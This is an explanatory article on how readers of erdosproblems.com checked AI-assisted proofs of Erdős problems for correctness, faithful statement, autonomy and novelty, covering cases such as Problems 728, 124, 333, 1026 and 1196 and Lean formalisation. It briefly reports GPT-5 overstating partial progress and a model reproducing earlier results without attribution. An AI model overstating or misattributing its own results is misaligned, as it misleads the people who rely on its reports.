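# The erdosproblems.com comment threads and the checking of AI-assisted proofs

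## What are the Erdős problem threads, and how did AI proofs come to be posted there?

Erdosproblems.com is a website where the mathematician Thomas Bloom catalogues the problems of Paul Erdős, who worked mainly in number theory (the study of whole numbers) and combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging finite collections of things). Each problem has its own page and, since August 2025, a thread where readers publicly post ideas, corrections and proofs. Within months, people were posting mathematics in the threads that AI systems had found or helped to find. Other readers checked it there, compared it with older papers and argued over who deserved the credit.

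### Erdős and Bloom's catalogue

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions in papers and in letters to mathematicians around the world, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. He often offered the first solver his own money, from $10 or $25 for a small problem to thousands of dollars for one he thought hard or important. He wrote more than 1,500 papers, so the questions were widely scattered. An institute in Hungary had gathered scans of many of the papers, but nobody had compiled the problems in them into one list.

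Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to do that in early 2023 because he found it hard to keep track of which problems were already solved. He meant the list for his own use and put it online so he could reach it from anywhere. The site started with a couple of hundred problems and ran on code ChatGPT wrote for him. He hoped that modern techniques would solve many of the obscure problems and leave a core of hard, interesting ones.

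The problems on the site reflect Bloom's reading of Erdős, because he chooses which ones to include and edits their wording. In the site's FAQ, he says he wants to include all the interesting Erdős problems, by a standard he calls personal and subjective. He counts any problem that has a prize or appears on one of Erdős's published problem lists, but usually not a "can this be improved?" at the end of a technical lemma. He also rewords statements that he finds too long or hard to understand, and asks readers to tell him if he has accidentally changed the content.

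### What "open" means

Bloom's site labels most problems either open or solved. "Open" here means only that Bloom knows of no solution, rather than the usual sense that nobody has solved the problem. He warns that a problem listed as unsolved may already have been solved, and tells readers to search the literature themselves before putting serious effort into one. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke write similarly, in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025), that "open" in practice means roughly that at least one professional searched the internet for a published solution and failed to find one.

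As a graduate student, Sawhney spent some time on what is now Problem 490 and recommended it to other students as a beautiful question. He eventually found that a 1976 paper had already solved it. The paper's title, "On a problem of P. Erdős", hardly helps anyone searching for it. Other solutions are in papers that never mention Erdős or that use the vocabulary of a different field. Searching for the site's problem numbers doesn't find older papers either, because the numbers originated in Bloom's catalogue.

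Many of the problems had also attracted very little attention. In December 2025 a team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on the 700 problems then marked open on the site, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report useful results on 13 of them. Nine of the 13 already had a solution in print. They attribute the "open" status of the problems they resolved to obscurity rather than difficulty. This fits the problems that AI systems settled first, but not the whole catalogue. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, agree that many of the problems solved by AI were obscure, and that mathematicians had forgotten them until the website made them popular. But they name three exceptions, including the unit distance problem, which is to find the greatest number of pairs that can lie exactly one unit apart among a given number of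 points in the plane. Mathematicians had written many papers on it before an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's conjecture in May 2026.

### A thread at work: Problem 1102

In August 2025, when the catalogue held nearly 1,000 problems, some colleagues suggested that Bloom add comment pages, and he again had ChatGPT write the code. Most threads stayed short, with perhaps a single comment that gave an example or remarked that the problem looked hard, but a few grew into detailed discussions between strangers.

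Some of these people were professionals, such as Sawhney and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, arguably the best-known mathematician alive. Others had no academic post. Wouter van Doorn, the fourth most prolific commenter by Quanta Magazine's account, works for a company that handles other companies' customer service. About a decade earlier he had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics at KU Leuven in Belgium. In 2024 he took six months' leave to work on mathematics because he thought he was still better at it than an AI but might not be for much longer.

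In October 2025 van Doorn left the first comment on Problem 1102, which concerns squarefree numbers. A whole number is squarefree if it has no repeated prime factor, so 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree and 18 = 2 × 3 × 3 is not. Erdős had asked in 1981 about increasing sequences for which adding any fixed whole number to every term gives only finitely many squarefree numbers. He guessed that such a sequence must grow fairly fast, but admitted that he could prove nothing about it.

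Early in November, van Doorn posted progress he had made towards an answer without AI. Later that day, Tao replied that he had found a flaw. They exchanged quick replies until Tao wrote that he now saw how the argument worked. They then collaborated on *Growth rates of sequences governed by the squarefree properties of their translates* (van Doorn and Tao, 2025), which answers several of Erdős's questions from Problems 1102 and 1103.

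Erdős had guessed wrong about the sequence's growth. Its terms must make up a vanishing share of the whole numbers, but that share can shrink as slowly as one likes. To build such a sequence, one requires that from some point on every term a has a + 1 divisible by 4, from some later point that a + 2 is also divisible by 9, then that a + 3 is divisible by 25, and so on through the squares of the primes. For any fixed n, all but finitely many of the numbers a + n are then divisible by the square of the nth prime, so they are not squarefree. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that numbers meeting any finite set of these conditions occur at regular intervals. Since one can introduce each new condition as late as one likes, the sequence need not grow fast. *Acta Arithmetica* published van Doorn and Tao's paper online in July 2026.

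Nobody had assigned Tao to referee the argument, and van Doorn had no university affiliation. The check happened because both men were reading the same page and Tao thought he saw a mistake. It depended on Tao being willing to object in public and on van Doorn understanding his own proof well enough to answer within hours.

### GPT-5 as a search tool

By the time of that exchange, people were already using AI on the site's problems, but to find old proofs rather than new ones. One evening in October 2025, Sawhney, then at Columbia University, was browsing the catalogue and stopped at Problem 339, which looked too easy to still be open. The problem concerns a set of whole numbers such that every large enough number is a sum of at most r members of the set. The question is whether the sums of exactly r different members must then make up a non-vanishing fraction of the whole numbers. In the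 past he would have tried one Google search after another. This time, he told Scientific American for its article *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?*, he put the problem into ChatGPT and it gave him a reference.

Finding a solution to Problem 339 was not trivial, because Erdős and Ronald Graham had raised the question in a 100-page paper full of other problems, and some 700 later works cite that paper. People had been discussing the problem in its thread without knowing that a solution existed. GPT-5 Pro located one on the first attempt, from a screenshot of the problem's page.

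Sawhney then worked with Sellke, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI. They gave GPT-5 every problem labeled open on the site and told it to search the internet for a solution or partial progress despite the label. Bubeck and colleagues list complete published solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial results on ten more. Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which the model invented a reference that solved a problem, although it sometimes overstated partial progress.

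Several of the finds required understanding the mathematics as well as searching. The solution to Problem 515 was in a 1984 paper that proves a more general theorem about a different class of functions and mentions neither Erdős nor his question. Christian Pommerenke had settled Problem 1043 in a 1961 paper, but he did so in a brief side comment between two theorems, and the published review of the paper overlooked it. Most of the work was in an earlier paper in German, which GPT-5 translated and explained so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify it. For Problem 750, GPT-5 found a result on a slightly different question and supplied the easy step that turned it into partial progress on Erdős's problem.

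In one case, GPT-5 contributed a new idea to a proof. Sawhney and Sellke combined it with earlier suggestions by van Doorn and two other commenters, Desmond Weisenberg and Stijn Cambie, to settle Problem 848.

### The dispute over "previously unsolved"

The first public accounts of the ten solutions were much less careful. Sellke wrote on social media that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, who headed OpenAI's science work, then announced that the model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". The Decoder observed that this sounded as if GPT-5 had produced the proofs itself.

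Bloom replied that the announcement was "a dramatic misrepresentation". *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) quotes his explanation: "GPT-5 found references, which solved these problems, that I personally was unaware of." Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called the episode embarrassing. Weil's post disappeared, and OpenAI staff who had spread the claim apologised.

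Bloom had listed the problems as open, but he did not use the word in its usual mathematical sense, so the label did not justify calling them "previously unsolved." He still called the model's ability to search the literature useful and impressive. OpenAI's full account, published a month later with Weil among its authors, included the ten solutions in a chapter on literature search.

The episode also led Bloom, Tao and others to report in the threads when searches with GPT-5 and other models found no earlier solution to a problem. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate". It makes an overlooked paper less likely but doesn't rule one out, so the problem's "open" label becomes somewhat stronger evidence than one person not knowing of a solution.

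### The counts

Attention to the site rose sharply after October 2025, and AI companies noticed that a public list of unsolved problems could also serve as a test for their models. Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 problems had changed from open to solved, some because a reader had rediscovered an old proof. By February 2026, Scientific American reported, AI tools had helped change about 100 problems from open to solved in about four months, mostly through literature search. The magazine took that figure from Tao's wiki, a public GitHub page where he sorts AI contributions to Erdős problems by kind.

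The table gives the totals as dated snapshots. The earliest comes from *You won't remember all my Erdős problems*, a 2024 post by escabeche on the forum MetaFilter, and the latest from *Erdős problems in the AI era*, Willems's chart of the database that Bloom and Tao maintain. Where a source gives only two of the three numbers, the third is calculated by subtraction.

| Date | Problems | Solved | Open or unresolved | Source |
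|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | 589 | 159 | 430 | escabeche |
| 31 October 2025 | 1,105 | 420 | 685 | Bubeck and colleagues |
| January 2026 | 1,179 | 483 | 696 | Feng and colleagues |
| August 2026 | 1,217 | 565 | 652 | Quanta Magazine |
| 17 October 2026 | 1,221 | 576 | 645 | Willems |

The number of solved problems rose by 261 between the first two rows, but there were only 111 changes of status in roughly the same period, so many problems must have been solved already when they were added to the catalogue. In the following year the solved total grew by 156 while the open total fell by only about 40, because Bloom kept adding problems. AI did not cause every change, and the dates alone are not enough to count the changes it did cause. Willems warns that they are not evidence of which model, if any, helped with a given solution.

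The October 2026 snapshot also records solutions in Lean for 318 problems. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check, and formalisation means rewriting a statement or a proof in that language. A small core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the axioms and from results already proved. A statement can be formalised before anyone knows whether it is true, and Google DeepMind maintains a public library of such statements for problems that are still open. A human reader has to check whether the Lean statement expresses what Erdős asked, because the kernel cannot. A Lean solution can enter the database before anyone has reviewed it, which is one reason why five of the 318 problems still counted as unresolved.

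### A "purely human benchmark"

In December 2025, as AI use around the site grew, Deleted User 968128 (2025) proposed adding AI tools that would track, cite and combine people's contributions. The proposal appeared in *the-story-of-erdos-problem-1026*, a discussion on the Lean community's chat server. Bloom declined, at least for the foreseeable future. He wanted to keep the site simple, as a "purely human benchmark", and to keep "one small corner human" when so much online text now comes from AI. He said that he used no AI to collect or transcribe the problems, and certainly none to invent new ones in Erdős's style.

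He objected to AI in the catalogue's content, though ChatGPT had written the site's code from the start. He did not try to restrict people who used AI. He said it was great that many were generating solutions with AI tools in their own way, and anyone who wanted an AI-assisted version of the site was free to build one elsewhere. Within a month, GPT-5.2 Pro had produced a proof for Problem 728. This was an early example of an autonomous solution, meaning that the mathematical ideas came from the AI system and people only prompted it and passed on its output. The site had no separate place to submit such proofs. Users could post them in a comment under the problem, as van Doorn had done with his argument, for any reader to check.

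## How does a thread test a claimed proof?

When someone posts a proof in a thread, other readers try to settle four questions:

- Does it answer the intended statement, meaning the version of the problem that Erdős most plausibly had in mind?
- Is it correct?
- Did the AI find it without human ideas?
- Had someone already published a solution?

A proof can pass one of these tests and fail another. All four came up for Problem 728 in January 2026.

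### The loophole in Problem 728

The problem is about factorials, such as 5! = 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The goal is to find how large the gap a + b − n can be when a!b! divides n!(a + b − n)! without a remainder. Erdős had already shown that if a!b! divides n! alone, the gap is at most a constant multiple of log n. The extra factor (a + b − n)! makes divisibility easier, so a larger gap might be possible.

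Taken literally, the problem has a trivial answer. If a = n, the gap is b, and both sides equal n!b!. For example, n = 10, a = 10 and b = 5 gives 10!5! on both sides. Since b can be any number, the gap can be as large as one likes.

One way to rule this out is to require a and b to be at most (1 − ε)n for some fixed ε > 0. The numbers n = 10, a = 7 and b = 5 satisfy this with ε = 0.3, and their gap is 2. The product a!b! is 604,800, and n!(a + b − n)! is 7,257,600, exactly 12 times as much. Finding cases like this with a gap larger than any chosen multiple of log n requires a nontrivial proof.

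### From a partial result to a full one

On 4 January, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, announced a proof. GPT-5.2 Pro had written an informal argument, and Aristotle, an AI system made by the startup Harmonic, had used it to produce a proof in Lean, so there was little doubt that the proof was correct. But the site's wording of the problem was still vague, and Barreto had settled only one reading of it. Other commenters discussed what Erdős must have meant and agreed to call the proof a partial result, according to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) by Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer and the site's most prolific commenter.

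The next day, Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could also work for the version the commenters had settled on. The model's reply was that it could, and on 6 January Aristotle produced a Lean proof from the new argument.

Some readers then thought the second proof relied on a person's mathematical observation, which would have meant the solution was not autonomous. Barreto explained that he had given the model no such observation, and Terence Tao vouched for the result's autonomy. The commenters had still helped by telling Barreto which statement to aim for. Tao described the problem as solved "more or less autonomously", after some feedback on an initial attempt. Autonomy is harder to check than correctness, because a finished Lean proof does not record where its ideas came from. Readers have to rely on what the person running the model tells them, or on saved conversations.

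The remaining check was the literature search. KoishiChan, a pseudonymous commenter, had often found earlier solutions to problems that AI had supposedly been the first to solve, but found none this time. Tao thought this was partly because Erdős had misformulated the problem, and the site's users had reconstructed a sensible version only in the previous few months. Few mathematicians would have had a reason to publish an answer to that version before then.

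### The proof, and Pomerance's reply

The proof takes n = 2m, b = m and a = m + k, so the gap is k. (The example above has m = 5 and k = 2.) If C(x, y) is the number of ways to choose y things from x, the condition becomes that C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m). In the example, 21 divides 252. The condition holds when no prime p divides C(m + k, k) more times than it divides C(2m, m). Ernst Kummer proved that the number of times p divides C(2m, m) is the number of carries when one adds m to itself in base p. In base 2, for instance, 5 is 101, and adding 101 to itself takes two carries, so 2 divides 252 exactly twice. The prime p divides C(m + k, k) at most as many times as it divides some single number among m + 1, …, m + k. If p is larger than 2k, each factor of p in that number forces a carry, so the condition always holds for p. For smaller primes, at least about a third of the digits of a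 typical m are big enough to force a carry, while very few m are just below a multiple of an unusually high power of p. Adding up the exceptional m for all these smaller primes shows that they can't cover every number from M to 2M once M is large, so at least one m in that range works for all primes at once, with k as large as any fixed multiple of log M.

Specialists knew this kind of argument. Commenters asked Carl Pomerance, a number theorist at Dartmouth College, what he thought of the proof. His 2015 paper on the same binomial coefficients used Kummer's theorem and showed that for each fixed k, the number m + k divides C(2m, m) for almost all m. On 11 January he replied that modifying his argument should give a result similar to the AI's.

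Pomerance (2026) then worked this out in *Remarks on the Middle Binomial Coefficient* and got a somewhat stronger result. He showed that for almost all m, C(m + k, k) divides C(2m, m) for every k up to exp(0.8√(log m)), a bound that eventually exceeds any multiple of log m. Tao had already noticed in the thread that the AI's argument could reach a bound of this form with a smaller constant in place of 0.8. So although the search had found no earlier solution, an expert could have derived one from a method published a decade before. Barreto, a co-author of the study by Feng and colleagues, stresses in it that the AI's arguments closely follow earlier human ones.

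AI systems solved two related problems, 729 on 10 January and 401 the next day, and commenters noticed that small changes to the argument for Problem 728 would settle both. Problem 729 is a similar question about a!b! and n!, but it ignores what happens at small primes. Problem 401 is a more precise version of 729. The argument still works because a typical m produces many more carries than Problem 728 needs, and for all but the small primes the extra carries make up for the missing factor (a + b − n)!. Sothanaphan extracted a general theorem that covers all three problems.

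### The wrong version: Problem 124

A few weeks earlier, Aristotle had solved Problem 124, which turned out to have two versions. The problem starts with several whole numbers, each at least 3, and a list of all their powers. The question is whether every large number can be written as a sum of different entries from this list, provided the starting numbers are small enough or numerous enough.

The answer depends on whether 1 counts as a power. If it does, each starting number contributes its own copy of 1, and the proof is short. The fractions 1/(d − 1) for the starting numbers d must add up to at least 1. This guarantees that when the list is in increasing order, each entry is at most one more than the sum of all the entries before it, so the sums never skip a number. Without the 1s this argument fails, and the claim needs another condition, because if all the starting numbers were even,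 for instance, every sum would be even too.

Aristotle had proved the version with the 1s. The news reached the Lean community's chat server on 30 November 2025, in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025). The mathematician Kevin Buzzard wrote that someone who knew the Erdős problems should confirm that the Lean statement was right before anyone got too excited. He also wanted someone to check that no solution was already in the literature.

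About three hours after the discussion began, Thomas Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked that question in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997. But in the original 1996 paper, Erdős and three co-authors had asked a harder version, which the AI's proof did not seem to address. Bloom suspected that Erdős might have miswritten the problem in the later collections, though he called this pure speculation. He also objected to describing the problem as unsolved despite 30 years of effort. He had not seriously tried it himself before putting it on the site, and he doubted that many others had. Boris Alexeev, who had run Aristotle on the problem, agreed that the harder version was still open.

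Checking the site's wording against a paper by Erdős does not always reveal such a flaw. Problem 75, on infinite graphs, matched one of his papers exactly, but that paper left out a condition on the size of the graph. Erdős had stated the problem correctly in two others. Feng and colleagues learned of the mistake only after consulting outside experts, when their AI had already correctly solved the flawed version.

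### Wrong steps and borrowed ideas

The same study contains an example of an error that is easy to miss. Problem 1040 has two parts, both about the area of the region where a polynomial is smaller than 1. Aletheia, Google DeepMind's research agent, correctly answered one part with a simple example. For the other, it cited a recent paper that seemed to settle the question, but its theorem requires assumptions that the problem doesn't make. The paper was real and on the right subject, so finding the mistake required comparing the theorem's assumptions with the problem's, not just checking that the reference existed.

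It can be impossible to tell whether an AI worked without human ideas. Feng and colleagues count GPT-5.2 Pro's solution to Problem 205 as autonomous, although it resembles a heuristic argument that Wouter van Doorn had posted in that problem's thread. Their own solution to Problem 1089, on how many points in a high-dimensional space force a given number of different distances, looks more suspicious because an offhand remark in a 1981 paper had already answered the question. Aletheia's log mentions that paper's sequel many times but shows no sign that Aletheia opened the paper itself. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely a case of "subconscious plagiarism", in which a model reproduces something from its training data without attribution, but they had no way to trace what the model had absorbed in training.

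### Already solved: Problems 333, 897 and 397

A thread can overturn a claim of novelty within hours. Early on Christmas morning, ten days before his post on Problem 728, Barreto posted an AI proof for Problem 333 that he believed was the first fully autonomous solution of an Erdős problem that no human had solved. A few hours later, KoishiChan pointed out that the answer followed from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman.

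Problem 333 concerns sets of whole numbers that make up a vanishing share of all whole numbers. The question is whether every such set A has a much thinner set B such that every member of A is a sum of two members of B. "Much thinner" means that the number of members of B up to N becomes negligible compared with √N as N grows. Erdős published the question in 1980, but he and Newman had already shown in 1977 that for most reasonably large sets of numbers up to N, any suitable B needs at least √N/2 members. Combining such sets at more and more widely spaced values of N gives a single infinite set A for which no thin B exists, so the answer is no.

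Feng and colleagues explain that KoishiChan's reply came from the Google DeepMind team. Aletheia had found the 1977 paper earlier that month, but the team was still checking its results and had not published them. The correction was fast partly because the search was already done. Barreto admitted the mistake and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches. Quanta Magazine reports that this was the second time it had happened to him, and he called it "quite gut-wrenching".

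For Problem 897, the AI system Archivara found a counterexample and Aristotle formalised it in Lean. The problem is about additive functions, which satisfy f(ab) = f(a) + f(b) whenever a and b have no common factor. The counterexample shows that such a function can sometimes be very large compared with log n at powers of primes without making similarly large jumps between neighbouring numbers. Eduard Wirsing had already published essentially the same construction in 1981. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 897* credits Wirsing with the construction and Archivara with rediscovering it. It also lists a variant that remains open, because the counterexample doesn't meet two stricter conditions that one might place on the function.

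Problem 397 turned out to be nearly identical to a problem from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad, so a search limited to research papers would have missed the earlier solution. The problem asks whether only finitely many products of the numbers C(2m, m) are equal to another such product with entirely different values of m. Aletheia, and later GPT-5.2 Pro with Aristotle, found the same infinite family of equal products. Its first member uses m = 3, 4 and 50 on one side and m = 2, 6 and 49 on the other.

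### Does a Lean proof make the discussion unnecessary?

People still have things to discuss after a computer has checked a proof. In a forum discussion started by cod1r, *Erdos problem #728 was solved more or less autonomously by AI*, an employee of Harmonic wrote that once a proof is in Lean, "there is no doubt that the proof is correct", assuming that someone has formalised the statement correctly. This is a strong argument about correctness. The commenters on 728 could concentrate on what the proof meant and whether it was new, whereas Tao and van Doorn had to argue about the logic of their proof for Problem 1102.

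A Lean statement may differ from the problem it is supposed to express, an error called a misformalisation. The mathematician John Baez noted that Aristotle found a trivial proof for Problem 480 that relied on such an error. These errors can be small. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 is 0, not −2, so the expression a + b − n in Problem 728 would become 0 whenever n was larger than a + b. This is harmless here because the problem requires the gap to be large, but the same convention could make another problem much easier than its author intended.

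The Lean version of Problem 728 also had to close the loophole. Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 728* requires the gap to lie between two multiples of log n, and a and b to be larger than εn. For large n, this rules out a = n, because the gap would then be b, which is far bigger than the upper limit. A note on the same page describes the site's wording, which lacked that limit, as trivial. According to the note, Barreto's result "appears to answer the question in the spirit it was intended", which is a human judgement about Erdős's intentions. The page belongs to the *Formal Conjectures* library, which relies on careful human review to catch misformalisations. Its maintainers also plan to run AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, on the statements from time to time, because an unexpectedly easy proof may be a sign that a statement is wrong.

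A Lean proof can also establish less than it seems to if it relies on added axioms. An author can declare any statement an axiom, and the kernel will accept whatever follows from it. This can be a reasonable way to use a published theorem that nobody has formalised yet, but the result then depends on that theorem. An author can also write "sorry" in place of a missing step. Both are easy to detect because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on. For *The uniform-constant Erdős unit-distance conjecture is false*, a formalisation of a disproof by Levent Alpöge, the list contains only Lean's three standard axioms, so the proof has no hidden assumptions.

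Misformalisation has remained a concern as AI proofs have become longer and more important. OpenAI's September 2026 proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with an added outside force came with about 230,000 lines of Lean. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) reports that mathematicians still disputed whether the formal statement matched the informal one.

Lean's kernel doesn't check whether a theorem is new either, and only a tiny share of the research literature exists in Lean to compare it with. Aristotle's formalisation of the counterexample to Problem 897 was correct, but Wirsing had reached the same result more than 40 years earlier.

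A Lean proof can also be very hard for people to read. Alexeev used Aristotle to simplify the proof of Problem 728, and Sothanaphan then worked with ChatGPT to rewrite the result as ordinary mathematics and checked it all by hand. Readers could then compare the argument with older work. Pomerance cited the write-up in his own note, which he had written without AI-generated Lean code. He thanked Alexeev, Sothanaphan, Tao and Paul Pollack for their comments and for pointing out errors.

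## Who gets the credit when AI helped to solve a problem?

Two AI systems worked on the proof of Problem 728, commenters settled what the question meant, and Pomerance showed that his older method gave a stronger result. A yes or no answer to "did AI solve it?" would leave out most of this. On his wiki, Tao instead classified such cases by what the AI did, how much people contributed, and whether anyone had already published a comparable proof.

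### Tao's categories

In their 2026 survey *From Solvers to Research*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues, including Tao, counted the entries in each category. When they read the wiki on 4 September 2026, its contributors had stopped updating it, and the latest data were from 30 June.

| Category | Problems | Entries | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 57 | 61 | Minor human involvement, no comparable earlier proof known |
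| AI, with an earlier proof found afterwards | 24 | 25 | Minor human involvement, comparable work turned up later |
| AI building on known work | 37 | 38 | Minor human involvement, comparable work known from the start |
| People and AI together | 116 | 132 | Significant human involvement |
| Literature search | 77 | 84 | AI-assisted search for earlier or related work |
| Formalisation | 184 | 185 | Putting a proof or result into Lean or a similar language |
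| Rewriting | 9 | 10 | Help with exposition |
| Computation | 3 | 3 | Help with calculations |

The "problems" column counts each problem once within a category, and the "entries" column counts every row in the wiki's tables. A problem with two separate AI contributions of the same kind adds one to "problems" and two to "entries". A problem can appear in more than one category, so adding up either column would count some problems more than once. The entries also include partial, incorrect and unverified results, so 57 is not the number of Erdős problems that AI has solved alone.

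An entry can change category without any change to the proof. An AI proof of Problem 281 was listed as having no known predecessor until someone posted an earlier solution in the thread. The entry then moved to the second category.

Tao attached several caveats to the wiki for anyone using it to judge AI's mathematical ability. The problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude, so two entries in the same category may represent very different achievements. The tables don't give a success rate because people seldom report failed attempts. The "open" labels are provisional. An AI proof may also lack context that a human author would normally provide, such as a comparison with earlier work or an explanation of which step is new, and somebody else then has to add it.

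In January 2026, Tao said that in the results so far, the more of the work AI had done, the easier or less novel the result tended to be. The fully autonomous solutions were short and mostly used standard techniques, and many were close to something already published. AI had also improved existing proofs, for instance by turning a partial solution into a full one. Moderately complicated new results came from long exchanges between people and AI tools. For the difficult research papers, people had done most of the mathematics and used AI for secondary tasks such as code, numerical work and references.

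### Problem 1026: many contributors in 48 hours

Problem 1026 is a good example of a long exchange between people and AI. In 1975 Erdős asked a rather vague question about the sums of monotone subsequences, which are numbers picked from a sequence in their original order that only increase or only decrease. Tao's December 2025 blog post, *The story of Erdős problem #1026*, describes how people and AI tools answered it.

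In the version that commenters settled on, one person writes down n positive numbers, and a second person picks the monotone subsequence with the largest sum. The problem is to find the share of the total that the second person can always get. For three numbers, the answer is two thirds. Any two numbers are monotone, so the second person can always take the two largest, which make up at least two thirds of the total, and a sequence like 100, 99, 101 allows barely more than that share.

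The table lists who and what contributed to the solution. daily.dev's *The story of Erdős problem 1026* summarises the same sequence of events.

| Contributor | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Desmond Weisenberg | A precise version of the question |
| Stijn Cambie | The answers for small n, and the conjecture that the share for k² numbers is 1/k |
| Aristotle, run by Boris Alexeev | A Lean proof of that conjecture |
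| KoishiChan | A simpler "blow-up" proof |
| A 2016 paper by Tidor, Wang and Yang | An earlier proof of the same result |
| AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's program for evolving code, run by Tao | Numerical evidence for other values of n |
| Tao and Alexeev | A conjectured exact formula for every n |
| AI-assisted literature searches | A connection with the problem of packing squares into a larger square |
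| A paper by Baek, Koizumi and Ueoro | The packing theorem needed to complete the proof |

Weisenberg and Cambie did their part in September 2025. The rest came together in December, within about 48 hours.

The blow-up proof relies on a theorem of Erdős and George Szekeres, which implies that any N different numbers contain a monotone subsequence with at least √N terms. The proof picks a large number M and replaces each number x in the sequence with a block of about (Mx)² numbers very close to x, arranged so that no monotone subsequence within the block has more than about Mx terms. If S is the largest sum of a monotone subsequence in the original sequence, then no monotone subsequence of the new sequence has more than about MS terms. But the theorem guarantees one with at least M√(Σx²) terms, so S is at least √(Σx²). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, √(Σx²) is at least the sum of all n original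 numbers divided by √n. For n = k², this gives the share 1/k.

The exact formula covers the other cases too. If n = k² + 2a + 1, with a between −k and k, the share is k/(k² + a). For six numbers, k = 3 and a = −2, so the share is 3/7.

The wiki lists Problem 1026 in two categories. Aristotle's proof fits the category for AI results where an earlier proof was found afterwards, and the exact formula fits the category for work by people and AI together. Neither entry fully reflects Aristotle's contribution. Deleted User 968128 pointed out that its proof led to the series of ideas that followed, even though nobody considered it especially novel. Tao thought that one or two mathematicians with simpler tools might eventually have put all the pieces together, but that it would have taken them weeks or months.

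### Problem 1196: one prompt and eight authors

Three months after Tao described his tradeoff, Problem 1196 became a clear exception to it. The problem is about primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another, such as {2, 5, 9, 21}. Erdős gave each set a score by adding up 1/(a log a) over its members a. In the 1960s, he and two co-authors conjectured that the score can exceed 1 only by an amount that shrinks to zero as the smallest member grows. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had the best previous bound, about 1.399.

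On 13 April 2026, Liam Price gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro. He was 23, had no advanced training in mathematics and did not know the problem's history. A commenter reproduced his prompt in *Amateur armed with ChatGPT solves an Erdős problem*, a forum discussion started by pr337h4m. Price told the model not to search the internet and described the task as a test of whether it could write "non-trivial, novel and creative proofs". He asked for a complete proof or disproof, and repeated after the problem statement that it might need creative elements. The model replied after 80 minutes. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, it took another 30 minutes to write up the result as a paper.

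The key idea is to move randomly from a number to one of its divisors. At each step, one divides the current number n by a prime power, choosing each power of a prime p that divides n with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, one can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with probabilities log 2 / log 12, log 2 / log 12 and log 3 / log 12. These add up to 1 because 2 × 2 × 3 = 12. Every number on the path divides the ones before it, so the path can pass through at most one member of a primitive set. One can also arrange for the path to pass through each large number a with probability close to 1/(a log a). The sum of these probabilities over the set is then at most 1 and close to the set's score.

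Price sent the output to Barreto, who realised it was special and alerted experts. Lichtman told Scientific American (*An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem*) that the raw proof was "quite poor" and that an expert had to work out its argument. Lichtman and Tao then shortened the proof.

The thread also produced new mathematics. Tao conjectured that the random process would leave an exact set of weights, close to 1/(a log a), unchanged. George Lowther proved that such weights exist, and Barreto and Will Sawin independently found a formula for them. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) credits each of these contributions in a footnote.

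That paper has eight authors, all human: Alexeev, Barreto, Yanyang Li, Lichtman, Price, Jibran Iqbal Shah, Quanyu Tang and Tao. Its final section describes the AI's part in each result. Autonomous runs of GPT-5.4 Pro produced the first proofs for Problem 1196 and the related Problem 1217. The paper also gives a new proof of another conjecture about primitive sets, which Lichtman had already proved. People suggested the random process and two supporting lemmas for that proof, and GPT-5.4 Pro helped with the rest. An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro helped with a fourth result. ChatGPT also searched for references, proofread the text and suggested remarks, five of which the authors used. The authors say that they wrote and reviewed the final proofs themselves, starting from the AI's versions where appropriate.

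Two of the eight authors had ties to OpenAI, which made the model. Alexeev lists it as his affiliation, and Barreto had said in the thread that he would soon join. These ties don't affect the proof, which the startup Math Inc. formalised in Lean with its AI system Gauss, but they are relevant to the authors' claims about the model.

### Was it luck?

How much credit the model deserves depends partly on how it found the idea. Price shared the chat, but it contains only a summary of the model's reasoning. In the thread archived with Bloom's *Erdős Problem #1196*, one commenter noticed that the summary never mentions the von Mangoldt function, which underlies the random process. People had run models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly reported the successes, so this run may have been lucky. The commenter asked for more runs without internet access, and for a promise to publish the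 results whether or not they succeeded.

Arb Research, a research consultancy, then shared ten further runs of GPT-5.4 Pro, eight of which ended with a claimed proof. Almost all used a random path through the divisors, but none highlighted the von Mangoldt process, which was prominent in the original. The model could therefore solve the problem repeatedly and in several ways, so its first solution was probably not a lucky guess. The runs also suggest that the problem was easier than its history implied. Tao told Scientific American that the people who had worked on it "collectively made a slight wrong turn at move one".

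Even so, an autonomous run had found a new method for a problem that specialists had tried to solve. OpenAI's unit distance result a month later was a stronger exception to the tradeoff. In August 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 open problems as especially interesting and difficult, and by 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them. Tao's January observation fairly described the results available then, but it did not hold as a general rule about AI.

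### Customs for giving credit

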